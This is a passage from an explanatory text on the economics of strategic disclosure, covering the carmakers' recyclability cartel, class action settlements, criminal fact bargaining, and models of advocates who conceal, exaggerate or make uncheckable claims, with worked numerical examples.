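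Scepticism helps less when advocates want to push the reactions of two audiences in opposite directions. A sceptical car buyer who reads that a car meets the 85 percent requirement assumes it does no better, since the maker would have advertised a higher figure. A sceptical regulator who knows that carmakers fear tougher rules should suspect that the car does better. Someone aware of both motives cannot easily tell why the maker gave no exact figure.

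The harm from the silence is less clear. Some of the people involved thought the figures were misleading. One Ford employee told the CMA that every vehicle was in theory 99 to 100 percent recyclable, and a Mitsubishi employee said that higher figures would reflect a different method of calculation, not a technical improvement. An Opel employee said that private customers were not interested in recyclability at the time, although leasing companies and other commercial customers might have been. There is some evidence of demand. In February 2007, a Mitsubishi importer asked for the recyclability of the L200 pickup because a prospective customer had asked. A Mitsubishi employee replied that giving out the real maximum would make the "gentleman's agreement" meaningless. The authorities found that the companies meant to restrict competition, but that finding does not show how many people would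 have bought another car.

### Settlement hearings

Courts can face the same problem when opponents settle. In an American class action, lawyers sue on behalf of a large group of people, most of whom take no part in the case. During the litigation, the class's lawyers and the defendant have reason to expose each other's weak points. Once they agree on a settlement, both want the judge to approve it, so the people who know most about its faults have little reason to point them out. Under Rule 23(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, she may approve a settlement that binds the class only if she finds it "fair, reasonable, and adequate".

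Suppose the class could expect to win $100 million at trial, and the two sides propose a settlement that pays the class $20 million and its lawyers $15 million. The defendant saves $65 million, and the lawyers may prefer a certain $15 million to the cost and risk of a trial. The class would be better off if the judge rejected the settlement, but neither side at the hearing has a reason to tell her that the class's claim is worth $100 million. The dispute over damages was roughly constant-sum between the defendant and the class, but it is no longer constant-sum once the lawyers stand in for the class, because their fee lets them gain from a settlement that leaves the class worse off.

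The rule lets class members object to a settlement and so act as the missing advocate. Since amendments in 2018, it has also barred anyone from paying an objector to drop an objection or an appeal unless the court approves. This addresses the weakness of the consumer group, which the two sellers could buy off. The parties must also tell the court about any related side agreement, and the Class Action Fairness Act of 2005 requires defendants to notify federal and state officials, who can intervene. But an ordinary class member with $50 at stake has little reason to hire a lawyer and study the file, so objections may come from people with other motives or not at all.

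A sceptical judge has a limited advantage over a naive one. She knows why both sides praise the settlement and can ask them to justify the amount, but she cannot make them prove what a jury would have awarded. It is hard to say how often judges approve poor settlements, because both sides prefer to leave out the evidence that would reveal one.

### Fact bargaining in criminal cases

Prosecutors and defendants can similarly agree to keep facts from a judge. In American federal courts, sentencing guidelines tie the recommended sentence to facts such as the quantity of drugs or the amount of money stolen. In fact bargaining, the two sides negotiate over which of these facts to put before the judge. In return for a guilty plea, a prosecutor might agree to state that a cocaine case involved 450 grams when the evidence supports 600, which lowers the recommended sentence. The defendant gets less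 time in prison, and the prosecutor gets a certain conviction without a trial. At a trial they would want opposite verdicts, but the plea is a third option that both may prefer, and it leaves the judge without all the facts.

The main check on what the parties tell the judge is a probation officer, who investigates the offence and the defendant's background and writes a presentence report for the judge. The Sentencing Commission's policy statement on plea agreements forbids misleading facts in the parties' stipulations and allows the judge to reject the stipulations with the help of that report. The officer does not gain from the bargain and so can reveal facts that both parties want hidden. But the officer usually depends on the prosecutor and the investigators for much of the information about the offence, and so may receive the same edited account as the judge.

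Even if the judge suspects that the real quantity was higher than the agreed one, she needs evidence before she can base a longer sentence on it. Court records are a poor guide to how common the practice is, because a successful bargain leaves only the agreed facts on record.

Some of these bargains can be defended. A judge who insisted on every fact might get fewer guilty pleas and more trials, and a prosecutor may agree to a lower figure because he thinks the guideline sentence is too harsh. The lighter sentence may even be the better outcome, but the judge has lost the chance to decide that for herself.

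### Whether someone will defect or enter

In some markets, silence like this cannot last, because an existing advocate or a newcomer will reveal what the others hide. We can identify these markets with simple arithmetic.

In the two-product example, a seller who reveals the harm loses all his sales, so no seller reveals it. Adding more sellers of the same kind does not change this. With ten of them, each earns 0.1 by staying silent and nothing by disclosing, and a newcomer whose product contains the same ingredient would also stay silent. But a newcomer with a safe product can prove the harm and take the whole market. Entry therefore helps only if someone can make a product without the fault and show buyers that he has done so.

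A firm has more reason to reveal a shared fault when most of the market would survive, when it cares less about future sales, and when it has more rivals. Suppose revealing the fault would permanently cut industry sales by 20 percent, but the firm that revealed it would get all the remaining sales for a year, after which the firms would again share them equally. If only one year mattered, either of two firms would reveal it, since 0.8 of the market is better than half. Now suppose each firm values next year's sales at 90 percent of this year's, which makes constant sales forever worth 10 times one year's sales. Staying silent forever is then worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. Speaking is worth 0.8 in the first year and 3.6 afterwards, or 4.4, so both stay silent. With ten firms, silence is worth only 1 to each and speaking is worth 1.52, so someone speaks.

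Established firms can respond to this danger by leaving potential defectors enough customers to profit from staying silent. *Dynamic Competition in Deceptive Markets* (Johnen, 2015) models firms that sell the same product, such as a credit card, with fees that naive customers overlook. The firms learn from past purchases which of their customers are naive and profit from them. A firm with no customers of its own earns nothing, so it educates other firms' customers about the fees to attract them, which reduces its rivals' profits. Because firms foresee this, each wants its rivals to have a substantial share of the market, and they compete less aggressively for customers from the start. The threat of exposure can therefore keep prices high even if no firm carries it out. Johnen finds the same pattern even if firms can educate only a tiny share of naive customers.

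In Gabaix and Laibson's model, even an outsider cannot profit from telling customers the truth, because the customers he educates stay with the firm that sells the subsidised printer. The two models differ in what happens after a customer learns the truth. An outsider helps her only if he can then offer her a better deal than the firm that has been misleading her.

The carmakers' agreement is a real test of the reply because it involved more than a dozen competitors, at least one of which wanted to advertise. Renault had a public target of using 50 kilograms of recycled material in every vehicle by 2015 and regarded recycled material as a competitive issue. In May 2007, the other carmakers objected to a video on Renault's website that claimed 95 percent recyclability, and the minutes record that a Renault employee would ask for a correction. When the French environment agency ADEME sent the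 carmakers a questionnaire about recycling, a small team drafted a common response, but Renault refused to accept it. The Charta of June 2007 then exempted Renault's promotion of recycled material. This exemption allowed the agreement to survive even though Renault was its most reluctant member, and the Commission later reduced Renault's fine because Renault had asked for the exemption.

The companies also watched one another, although one participant told the CMA that the Charta was not binding and that disputes had no consequences. In 2009, a Jaguar Land Rover employee asked the British trade association to remove individual manufacturers' examples from a draft sustainability report, and the published version left out Renault's target. The same year, a Ford employee advised colleagues planning a publicity campaign to say only that Ford's vehicles met the legal requirements, because "we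 are not allowed to say more on this". Objections from other companies and employees' checks on their own companies' advertisements seem to have been enough to sustain the agreement.

Mercedes-Benz eventually revealed the cartel to the Commission, applying for leniency in September 2019, more than 17 years after the first meetings and two years after the infringement ended. It avoided a fine of around €35 million by doing so. Stellantis, Mitsubishi and Ford cooperated after inspectors arrived in March 2022. Mercedes-Benz came forward for a reward that competition law had created, and its disclosure was too late for anyone who had bought a car in the meantime. Cases like this also make defection look more reliable than it is, because secrets that every party keeps do not appear in any record.

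## Advocates who may not know the facts

The carmakers knew how recyclable their cars were, and the two sellers knew whether their shared ingredient was harmful. But in many disputes, the advocate who would gain by correcting the decision maker's mistake does not know it is one. A patient may suspect that a hospital treated him carelessly but have no access to the evidence that would show it. Milgrom and Roberts's theorem does not cover this case, because it requires some advocate both to know the truth and to want it known. Silence is also harder to interpret when an advocate may not know the facts, because the decision maker cannot tell whether he is hiding something or has no information to reveal.

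### Feigned ignorance

Economists usually model this problem as Ronald Dye did in his 1985 paper *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. An advocate has evidence with probability p and otherwise has none. He can show or withhold any evidence he has, but he cannot prove that he has none. A seller with a bad test report can therefore withhold it and pass for one who never ran the test.

In the five-quality example, suppose there is no critic and the seller knows the quality only half the time. A sceptical buyer who hears nothing has to allow for both explanations. Kartik and colleagues, whose model builds on Dye's, give a general formula for her belief. In this example it becomes

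value of a silent product = [(1 − p) × A + p × F × C] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × F],

where A is the average of all five qualities, F is the fraction of them that an informed seller conceals, and C is the average of the concealed ones. If informed sellers conceal a 1 or a 2, a silent product is worth (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 1.5) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 2.57. A seller with a 2 prefers this to the 2 he would get by disclosing, while a seller with a 3 does better to disclose. Unravelling stops there.

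The sceptical buyer pays the right price on average, but she cannot tell the silent products apart. She overpays by 1.57 when the seller conceals a quality of 1 and by 0.57 when the seller conceals a 2, and she underpays by an average of 0.43 when the seller does not know the quality. Ignorant sellers therefore receive less because other sellers conceal low quality, even though they have hidden nothing themselves. The naive buyer still pays 3 for every silent product. She overpays by an average of 0.3 per purchase, half as much as when the seller always knew the quality, because an ignorant seller cannot choose which qualities to hide.

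Sellers disclose more when a sceptical buyer expects them to have evidence. If the seller knows the quality 90 percent of the time, the sceptical buyer values a product at only 1.71 when the seller is silent, so a seller whose product has quality 2 now discloses. The naive buyer doesn't benefit in this way, because she values the product at 3 when the seller is silent, however likely the seller is to be informed.

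Suspicion does not always hurt an advocate much, though. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2025) analyse a sender who gathers information privately and then chooses what to prove. The receiver does not know how many experiments he could run, so she may doubt that he has shown her everything. Arieli and Stewart find that, under general conditions, he still does as well as if he could have committed in advance to an experiment of his choice and to publishing the result.

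### A well-informed advocate against a poorly informed one

Suppose the state is either high or low, with equal probability, and the decision maker wants to pick the option that matches it. Advocate 1 always wants her to pick "high" and knows the state with probability 0.9. Advocate 2 always wants her to pick "low" and knows the state with probability 0.3. Either can prove the state at no cost if he knows it. For example, advocate 1 could be a hospital that wants a court to find its care met a high standard, and advocate 2 could be the patient suing it.

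If the state is high, advocate 2 has no reason to speak, and advocate 1 proves it unless he is ignorant, so both are silent with probability 0.1. If the state is low, only advocate 2 would prove it, so both are silent with probability 0.7. After hearing nothing from either, the correct belief that the state is high is therefore

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.125.

When both advocates are silent, a naive decision maker still gives each state a probability of 0.5. If she picks "high" when undecided, she is wrong whenever the state is low and advocate 2 does not know it, which happens in 35 percent of all cases. With advocate 1 alone, she would be wrong in 50 percent, since nobody would ever prove that the state was low. Advocate 2 therefore helps her, but much less than he would if he always knew the facts. A sceptic picks "low" when both are silent and errs only when the state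 is high and advocate 1 does not know it, which is 5 percent of all cases. Naivety accounts for 30 of the naive decision maker's 35 percentage points of error.

The table shows how both decision makers fare as the advocates become more or less likely to know the state. The naive decision maker always picks "high" when undecided.

| Advocate 1 knows the state | Advocate 2 knows the state | Correct belief in "high" after silence | Naive decision maker errs | Sceptic errs |
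|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | never | 0.09 | 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 30% | 0.125 | 35% | 5% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.5 | 5% | 5% |
| 30% | 30% | 0.5 | 35% | 35% |
| 30% | 90% | 0.875 | 5% | 5% |

When the two advocates are equally likely to know the state, double silence is equally likely in both states. It therefore carries no information, and a naive decision maker loses nothing by ignoring it, whatever her initial belief. She can still often be wrong, because the advocates may not know the state. If each knows it only 30 percent of the time, she and the sceptic are each wrong in 35 percent of cases.

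Naivety does harm when one advocate is more likely than the other to know the state. If advocate 1's chance of knowing it rises from 30 to 90 percent while advocate 2's stays at 30, the sceptic's error rate falls from 35 percent to 5. The naive decision maker's error rate does not change, because she fails to use the information that silence now contains.

The two decision makers also benefit from different reforms. Raising advocate 2's chance of knowing the state from 30 to 90 percent would cut the naive decision maker's errors from 35 to 5 percent. It would not reduce the sceptic's errors, because the sceptic already infers from advocate 1's silence what advocate 2 would reveal. Pretrial discovery, which lets each party to an American lawsuit demand documents from the other, should therefore matter most where judges or jurors are bad at interpreting silence.

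### The burden of proof

The naive decision maker's error rate in this example depends on what she does when nobody has proved anything. If she picked "low" instead of "high", she would err in only 5 percent of cases, matching the sceptic's error rate without drawing any inference. A burden of proof can settle that choice, because it determines which side loses if neither proves its case.

Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, analyses an arbitrator who must decide how much compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff. She relies on the two parties' submissions, which she can verify, but she cannot verify how much each party knows, so the unravelling argument fails. Shin derives a simple decision rule that includes uncertainty about the quality of each party's information as a parameter, so the arbitrator can adjust the rule when one party becomes better informed.

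In the high-or-low example, the odds of high to low when both advocates stay silent are (1 − 0.9) to (1 − 0.3), or 1 to 7. The decision maker should therefore rule against the better-informed advocate unless wrongly picking "low" is more than seven times as harmful as wrongly picking "high". Criminal courts make roughly this kind of exception. A defendant often knows better than anyone what he did, but the prosecution bears the burden of proof because convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one.

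Shin later used the burden of proof to compare two ways of settling a dispute in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998). The arbitrator either hears both parties or investigates herself. Shin finds that hearing the parties is strictly better, even if the arbitrator's own investigation would leave her as well informed, on average, as they are, because she can place the burden of proof so that she learns the most from an inconclusive contest. In a 1996 draft, Shin attributes the advantage to increasing returns, since each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last, which isn't true of the arbitrator's own information.

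The example shows how this can happen, although it is much simpler than Shin's model. The two advocates' chances of knowing the state average 60 percent. An investigator with a 60 percent chance would leave the decision maker guessing in 40 percent of cases and wrong in 20 percent. A sceptic who hears the two advocates is wrong in only 5 percent. If both advocates had a 60 percent chance, she too would be wrong in 20 percent of cases. Unequal chances help her because she can infer more from the silence of the advocate who probably knows.

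This advantage depends on scepticism or a well-chosen rule. A naive decision maker who tosses a coin when undecided is wrong in 20 percent of cases with the two advocates, the same as with the investigator. If she always picks "high" when undecided, she is wrong in 35 percent of cases, which is worse than with the investigator. The comparison also depends on how much information the investigator has. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that Shin's advocates receive two independent pieces of information, while his investigator receives one. In the example, an investigator with independent access to both advocates' sources would know the state 93 percent of the time, which would reduce errors to 3.5 percent.

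Even sceptical courts may need a rule about the burden of proof. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (Demougin and Fluet 2007) considers a patient who sues a physician for negligence. Both have some basic evidence, and either may also have access to the rest. If the physician expects to lose on the basic evidence, he will produce anything further that helps him. If he produces nothing, that suggests he has nothing helpful, and the court is justified in ruling against him. But if he expects to win on the basic evidence, he has no reason to pay to produce more. His silence then means little, the court can reasonably reject the claim, and the patient does not sue.

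Either expectation can therefore be self-fulfilling, even when everyone reasons correctly. A legislature or higher court can select the better outcome by putting the burden of proof on the physician. Demougin and Fluet find that a more active judge can do the same by announcing during the trial how he will rule if he receives no further evidence. They judge outcomes by how well each encourages physicians to take care, not by the number of correct verdicts.

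Their court is sophisticated, but a burden of proof may be even more useful to a naive one. The rule-maker has to know which side is more likely to have the evidence, while the judge only has to notice whether that side has produced any. The rule-maker's scepticism can therefore protect a judge who has none. But if the rule-maker is wrong about which side is better informed, a naive judge will repeat the mistake in every case.

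### Like-minded experts

Bhattacharya and Mukherjee (2011), in *Strategic Information Revelation when Experts Compete to Influence*, study several experts who try to sway a judge. An informed expert knows the state and cannot lie about it, but he can pretend to be uninformed. Each expert's preferred decision does not depend on the state. They find that the judge may do best with experts who share the same extreme agenda, rather than with opposed experts, and that she can do worse when one of the experts becomes more likely to be informed.

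Agreement between advocates might help a sceptical decision maker. Suppose high and low states are equally likely, and two advocates each have an independent 50 percent chance of knowing the state. If one wants "high" and the other "low", silence from both is equally likely in either state, and the sceptic is wrong in 25 percent of cases. If both want "high", they never reveal a low state, and a high state stays hidden only when neither knows it, which has a probability of one quarter. A sceptic who hears nothing then thinks the state is high with probability 0.2 and picks "low". She is wrong in only 12.5 percent of cases, because either advocate would have revealed a high state if they knew of it, so silence from both is stronger evidence of a low one.

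The ranking is reversed for a naive decision maker who picks "high" when undecided. With opposed advocates, she is wrong in 25 percent of cases, like the sceptic. With two advocates who both want "high", she is wrong in 50 percent, because neither ever corrects her. The case for like-minded experts therefore depends on the decision maker being able to treat their silence as evidence against the option they want.

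Opposing advocates can also make each other's silence less suspicious. The seller in the earlier example knows the quality of his product 90 percent of the time. When he alone faces a sceptical buyer, he conceals the quality only when it is 1. If there is also a critic who knows the quality half the time, the buyer thinks better of a product she hears nothing about, because the critic would often have exposed a 1. She values it at 2.08, so the seller conceals a 2 as well.

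Suppose the buyer pays what she thinks the product is worth and must also decide what to do with it. She should scrap it if its quality is 1, repair it if it is 2 and use it as it is if it is 3 or more. With the seller alone, a sceptical buyer scraps every product the seller is silent about and is wrong in 8 percent of all cases. When a critic who speaks for free is added, the products that neither advocate speaks about include as many 2s as 1s. Whatever she does with those products, she is wrong in at least 16 percent of all cases, at least twice as often as with the seller alone.

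Kartik and colleagues prove more generally that when two opposed advocates would see the same evidence but either may have missed it, each discloses strictly less than he would alone, even if disclosure is free. Some decision makers would then do better with either advocate alone than with both. Bhattacharya and Mukherjee had found that adding an expert can hurt the decision maker only if the experts' preferences are not extreme, but Kartik and colleagues show that this depends on what the decision maker cares about. The buyer's estimate of the quality improves when the critic is added if it is judged by the usual measure, average squared error.

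A naive buyer avoids this problem. She values a silent product at 3 with or without a critic, so his presence cannot make silence look more innocent to her. The seller conceals a 1 or a 2 in either case. With the seller alone, she uses every such product as it is and is wrong in 40 percent of all cases. The critic's disclosures reduce this to 20 percent. She still makes more mistakes than the sceptic, even though the critic helps her and harms the sceptic.

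### Paying to disclose and paying to conceal

Costs also link advocates' disclosures. When their evidence is separate, adding an advocate changes what the others reveal only if disclosing or concealing information is costly. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) explains the effects of both costs with a single theorem and also applies it to advocates who can falsify their information at a cost.

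The theorem concerns two people who disagree. Suppose Anne thinks the state is high with probability 0.7, Bob thinks 0.3, and both agree that a test is right 80 percent of the time. Bob expects his belief after the test to average 0.3, the same as his current belief. Anne thinks a positive result is more likely than he does, so she expects his belief to average 0.43. If the test were perfect, she would expect it to average 0.7. The more informative the evidence, the more each expects it to move the other's belief toward their own.

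This is why the seller with moderately good evidence was less willing to pay for disclosure once he faced a critic. Like Anne, he expected the other side's evidence to bring the buyer's view somewhat closer to his own, at no cost to him. He was not free-riding, because the critic wanted the opposite result.

A penalty for concealment reverses the gap. An advocate who risks a fine by concealing evidence must expect the decision maker to think better of his case than he does. He expects other people's evidence to move her belief closer to his own, so the more they disclose, the less he gains by staying silent.

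Kartik and colleagues construct an example in which adding an opponent harms the decision maker. The state is high or low with equal probability. Each advocate has evidence with probability 0.8. That evidence is conclusive with probability 0.3, and otherwise points to the right state with probability 0.7. Disclosing it lowers the advocate's payoff by 0.36, where moving the decision maker from certainty that the state is low to certainty that it is high is worth 1. The decision maker's loss is the squared difference between her estimate and the truth, which averages 0.25 if she learns nothing.

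In the decision maker's best equilibrium with one advocate, who wants her to think the state is high, he discloses all his favourable evidence. If he withheld an inconclusive piece, she would put the probability of a high state at 0.307. Disclosing it gives him 0.7 minus the cost of 0.36, or 0.34, which is slightly better. Her average loss is 0.1864. With an opponent, the advocate expects 0.464 if he stays silent, so he discloses only conclusive evidence. The opponent does the same, and her average loss rises to 0.19.

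This increase is only about 2 percent, and Kartik and colleagues chose the numbers to show that harm is possible, not that it is common. They also find that a slightly higher disclosure cost can undo the increase. At a cost of 0.38, there is an equilibrium in which one advocate does not disclose and the other behaves as though he were alone, which returns the decision maker's loss to 0.1864. A lower disclosure cost is therefore not always better for her when she hears two advocates, although it is when she hears one.

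Kartik and colleagues assume that the decision maker updates correctly, but the same numbers can be used to work out what would happen to a naive one. With a single advocate, she stays at 0.5 when he is silent. He prefers that to the 0.34 he would get by disclosing inconclusive evidence, so he shows her only conclusive proof, and her average loss is 0.22. An opponent would show her his conclusive proof as well, which reduces her loss to 0.19. Adding the opponent makes the sceptic worse off, and the two decision makers then lose the same amount. This is because the advocates are equally well informed, so the sceptic can infer nothing when both are silent.

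The theorem about disagreement does not apply directly to a naive decision maker, since it requires her to update on an advocate's silence as well as on what he discloses. The result about free disclosure does carry over. She keeps her initial belief when an advocate is silent, so he discloses any evidence that would move her belief in his favour, whatever the others do. A simpler effect of costs also carries over. If an opponent is likely to prove his own case conclusively, an advocate may gain nothing by paying to disclose weaker evidence or by risking a fine to hide unfavourable evidence.

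Which cost matters more depends on the setting. Kartik and colleagues suggest that disclosure costs matter most where lawyers must prepare and review evidence, or where a firm would reveal secrets to its competitors. Concealment costs may matter more where the law imposes a duty to disclose, as it does on American prosecutors, who must give the defence any material evidence that favours the defendant. Where disclosure is costly, even a little free information from elsewhere can leave a sceptical decision maker with only one advocate worse off, by discouraging that advocate.

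These conclusions hold whether the advocates speak together or in turn, and even with some uncertainty about which side each is on. They depend more on the advocates' payoffs. Kartik and colleagues assume that each advocate gains in proportion to the decision maker's belief, and they show that the effects of costs can reverse without this assumption. The assumption fails, for example, for a litigant who wins everything once the court's belief passes one half.

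### Paying to find out

So far the advocates' chances of knowing the facts have been fixed, but in practice they depend on how hard each side looks. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) makes a different argument for advocates on this basis. In its model, a principal hires people to gather information, which takes effort. She cannot observe how hard they work and can make their pay depend only on her final decision. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, hiring two advocates with opposed interests is better than hiring one unbiased agent, because the principal gets more information or pays the people she hires less.

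If a single agent finds good arguments both for and against a project, they may cancel out, and the principal may make the same decision as if the agent had found nothing. Pay that depends on the decision then cannot reward his effort. An advocate for one side has a clearer incentive because he is paid when the decision goes his way. He leaves the search for opposing evidence to someone else.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) reach a less favourable conclusion in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*. Their experts first choose how much to learn and then decide what to disclose, and they may find different things. If the experts' payoffs are proportional to the decision maker's belief, then when one expert invests more in information, the others invest less. The decision maker may therefore prefer one biased expert to two with opposite biases.

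Dewatripont and Tirole compare two advocates with one unbiased agent, and the principal in their model chooses how to pay them. Kartik, Lee and Suen compare several biased experts with one biased expert, and the experts have their own motives. A company that can design its reviewers' contracts is closer to the first case, while a court or legislature, which has to listen to whoever has a stake, is closer to the second.

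A decision maker's naivety also affects how much advocates investigate. Suppose neither advocate in the high-or-low example knows the state at first. Each can learn it for certain at a cost of 3, and getting the decision he wants is worth 10. Suppose also that a naive decision maker tosses a coin when she hears nothing. An advocate who investigates then has a one-half chance of finding that the truth favours him, and proving it raises his chance of winning from one half to one. Investigating is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5, less than its cost, so neither advocate does it. The decision maker is wrong half the time, even though the two advocates are perfectly matched.

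A sceptic may do better. If she expects advocate 1 to have investigated, she treats his silence as proof that the state is low. He then loses unless he proves that it is high, so investigating is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to him, and he pays for it. She decides correctly every time, and advocate 2 has no reason to investigate too. But if she expects nobody to investigate, she infers nothing from silence, nobody investigates, and she too is wrong half the time. As in the medical case, either expectation can be self-fulfilling.

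A burden of proof removes the bad outcome for both decision makers. If the rule is to pick "low" unless someone proves "high", advocate 1 gains 5 from investigating, whether or not the decision maker can interpret silence. The opposite rule would give advocate 2 the same incentive. The choice of rule matters when investigating is harder for one side. Suppose the patient would have to spend 8 to learn what the hospital can learn for 3. If the rule favours the hospital unless the patient proves otherwise, nobody investigates, and a naive court always finds for the hospital, even in the half of cases where its care was poor. If the hospital bears the burden of proof, it investigates, and the court decides every case correctly.

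## Claims that cannot be checked

The hospital in the last example could prove that its care was good once it had looked into the matter, but advocates also make many claims that nobody can verify. Grossman's patient cannot check a claim that a man is the best ulcer doctor in the world, or a rival's claim that he is the worst. When claims cost nothing to make and nobody can check them, Milgrom and Roberts's theorem fails, even if the advocates all know the facts and have completely opposed interests.

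### Why the proof fails

The proof relied on an advocate who prefers the full-information decision and can bring it about by proving the state. If he cannot prove the state, he can only assert it, and the decision maker learns nothing from an assertion the advocate would have made even if it were false. A seller says his product has quality 5 whether its quality is 5 or 1, and the critic says it has quality 1 in both cases. An honest seller cannot distinguish himself from a dishonest one, because both can make the same statements.

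More elaborate arguments would not help. The seller wants the highest valuation and the critic the lowest, whatever the quality, so they play the same zero-sum game at all five quality levels. In equilibrium, a zero-sum game gives each side the same average result every time, so the buyer's average valuation must be the same for a product of quality 1 as for one of quality 5. If she learned anything useful from the claims, she would value better products more highly on average, so she learns nothing useful. *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024) reaches the same conclusion for a choice between two options when each advocate always wants the same one.

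A sceptical buyer and a naive buyer both ignore the claims and pay 3 for every product, which is wrong by 1.2 on average. Greater scepticism would not reduce this error, because the claims contain no information about the products.

### Splitting the difference

A credulous buyer also needs a rule for contradictory claims, because she cannot believe both that a product is a 5 and that it is a 1. If she believes whoever speaks last, the order of speaking determines what she believes. A less arbitrary rule is to take the average.

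Suppose a court must decide what share of a loss the defendant should pay, from 0 to 1, and every share is equally likely to be right. The court believes both lawyers and averages their claims. The plaintiff's lawyer claims 1 and the defendant's lawyer claims 0, because a milder claim would move the average against the lawyer's own client. The court therefore chooses 0.5 in every case and misses the right share by 0.25 on average. This is half the error it would make if it heard and believed only one lawyer, but a court that ignored both and always chose 0.5 would do just as well. If a second lawyer for the plaintiff also claims 1, the average rises to two thirds.

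Averaging works much better if lies are expensive and the scale has no ends. An advocate who exaggerates may have to fabricate documents, and he risks his reputation or a charge of perjury. Suppose that each advocate gains or loses one unit for each unit by which the decision rises, and that a lie of size z costs him k × z². Raising his claim by one unit moves the average by only half a unit, so he keeps exaggerating until the extra cost, 2kz, reaches one half. That happens at z = 1/(4k). If the true value is x, the two claims are

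x + 1/(4k₁) and x − 1/(4k₂),

and their average misses the truth by

(1/8) × (1/k₁ − 1/k₂).

If lying costs the two advocates the same, their lies cancel out and the credulous decision maker gets the right answer. The lies only cost the advocates money. If k₁ is 0.5 and k₂ is 2, the first advocate exaggerates by 0.5 and the second by only 0.125, so the decision is too high by 0.1875. If the first advocate were alone, the decision maker would believe him completely, and he would exaggerate by 1. His rival removes more than four fifths of that error, mostly by reducing the influence of his claim.

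A sceptic who knows both costs can remove the rest by subtracting 0.1875 from the average. The advocates have no reason to lie more in response, because a fixed deduction does not change what they gain from exaggerating further. Vaccari (2023), in *Competition in Costly Talk*, describes a similar model by Emons and Fluet, in which two equally informed advocates inflate their reports in opposite directions and the decision maker infers the truth. But the sceptic needs to know the costs, because the two claims are always 0.625 apart, and from that gap she can learn only how much the advocates have exaggerated in total, not which of them exaggerated more.

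A well-chosen rule can again make up for the decision maker's lack of scepticism. If the credulous decision maker gives the second advocate's claim twice the weight of the first's, the first exaggerates by one third and the second by one sixth, so the weighted errors cancel. The advocates' combined cost of lying is also lower, at about 0.11 instead of 0.16. As with the burden of proof, someone else can work out the rule in advance, but that person has to know which advocate has the lower cost of lying.

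### What a sceptic can learn from free claims

Most advocates are less opposed than the seller and the critic. If each advocate sometimes agrees with the decision maker, even claims she cannot check can inform her. In the earlier hospital example, the committee should adopt a drug only if its net benefit is above zero. Suppose the benefit is equally likely to be anywhere from −3 to 3. The manufacturer wants the committee to adopt the drug if the benefit is above −2, and the insurer only if it is above 1. Neither can prove anything, so each recommends the decision it wants.

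When both advocates recommend adoption, the benefit must be above 1, and when both recommend rejection, it must be below −2. When they disagree, a sceptical committee knows that the benefit is between −2 and 1. The average benefit in that range is −0.5, so the committee rejects the drug. It is wrong only if the benefit is between 0 and 1, which is one sixth of all cases. With the manufacturer alone, it would have followed his recommendation and been wrong in a third of cases. A credulous committee can follow the advocates when they agree, but it needs a rule for when they disagree. If it adopts the drug when they disagree, it is wrong in a third of all cases, the same as with the manufacturer alone.

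Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, analyse two perfectly informed experts who may want to sway a decision in different directions and to different degrees. A single expert withholds substantial information. Adding a second expert helps if the two have opposite biases, but never if they are biased in the same direction, and no equilibrium reveals everything. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), finds that full revelation may be possible if the experts can rebut each other in an extended debate and are not too far apart. Krishna and Morgan conclude that "a cabinet of extremists is of no value", which applies to the seller and the critic.

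Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that a decision maker can do better when a decision has more than one part. Suppose a mayor must set budgets for schools and roads, and the right amount for each is $50 million. The mayor has two advisers, and both exaggerate. One wants to move money from schools to roads, so he recommends $30 million for schools and $70 million for roads. The other wants to spend more on both, by equal amounts, so he recommends $60 million for each. If the mayor averages the recommendations, he will set the wrong budget for both schools ($45 million) and roads ($65 million).

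The mayor can do better by relying on each adviser only for what he has no reason to lie about. The first wants to change the division of the money but not the total, and his figures add up to the correct total of $100 million. The second wants to change the total but not the difference between the budgets, and his figures give the correct difference of zero. A total of $100 million and a difference of zero mean $50 million for each budget. If the mayor always combines their advice this way, the first adviser can change only the total and the second only the difference, so neither gains by lying.

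According to *Communication with multiple senders* (Vespa and Wilson, 2016), this method works only if the advisers' biases point along different lines. If the second adviser wanted to move money from roads to schools, both would misstate the division, and the mayor would have no reliable source for it. The method therefore fails for advocates who want exactly opposite things, although such advocates are ideal when they can prove the facts. It can also fail if some decisions are impossible, because a false recommendation might combine with an honest one to imply a negative budget, and an adviser might benefit from whatever the mayor does next.

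Vespa and Wilson tested the method on 249 students at New York University. In each round, two advisers saw the correct point on each of two circles. Each recommended a pair of points to a decision maker, who then chose a pair. She earned more for choosing points closer to the correct ones, while each adviser wanted her to choose points that differed from the correct ones by a known amount. In the easiest version, each adviser was unbiased about a different circle, so she only had to follow the unbiased adviser on each. In the other versions, the biases were almost the same size but pointed in different directions, like those of the mayor's advisers. Full revelation remained an equilibrium, so only the framing of the problem had changed.

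On a scale where 0 is no communication and 100 is full revelation, decision makers scored 77 in the easiest version, 56 in an intermediate one and 39 in the version that most resembles the mayor's problem. In the last five rounds of the easiest version, they chose the exact answer from the 129,600 possibilities in 58 of 240 decisions. In the two harder versions, they did so in one of 665 decisions.

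Most advisers exaggerated in the direction of their own bias, much as the theory predicts, though less consistently in the harder versions. In the hardest version, a decision maker who followed the theory in responding to their actual recommendations would have scored 72. The actual decision makers ignored what the recommendations about one circle revealed about the other. They did show some skepticism. They usually gave more weight to the less biased adviser when the two were biased in opposite directions, and many discounted the claims when both were biased the same way. Even treating the circles separately, they could have scored 59 with the best rule. Their averaging was also fragile, because it gave the advisers an incentive to exaggerate more.

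The easiest version suggests a way to help people who cannot make these inferences. The mayor could ask the first adviser only for the total and the second only for the difference. Vespa and Wilson suggest that whoever controls the terms of a debate might improve it by framing questions this way. That person must understand the advisers' biases, but the decision maker only has to follow the answers.

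### Many voices
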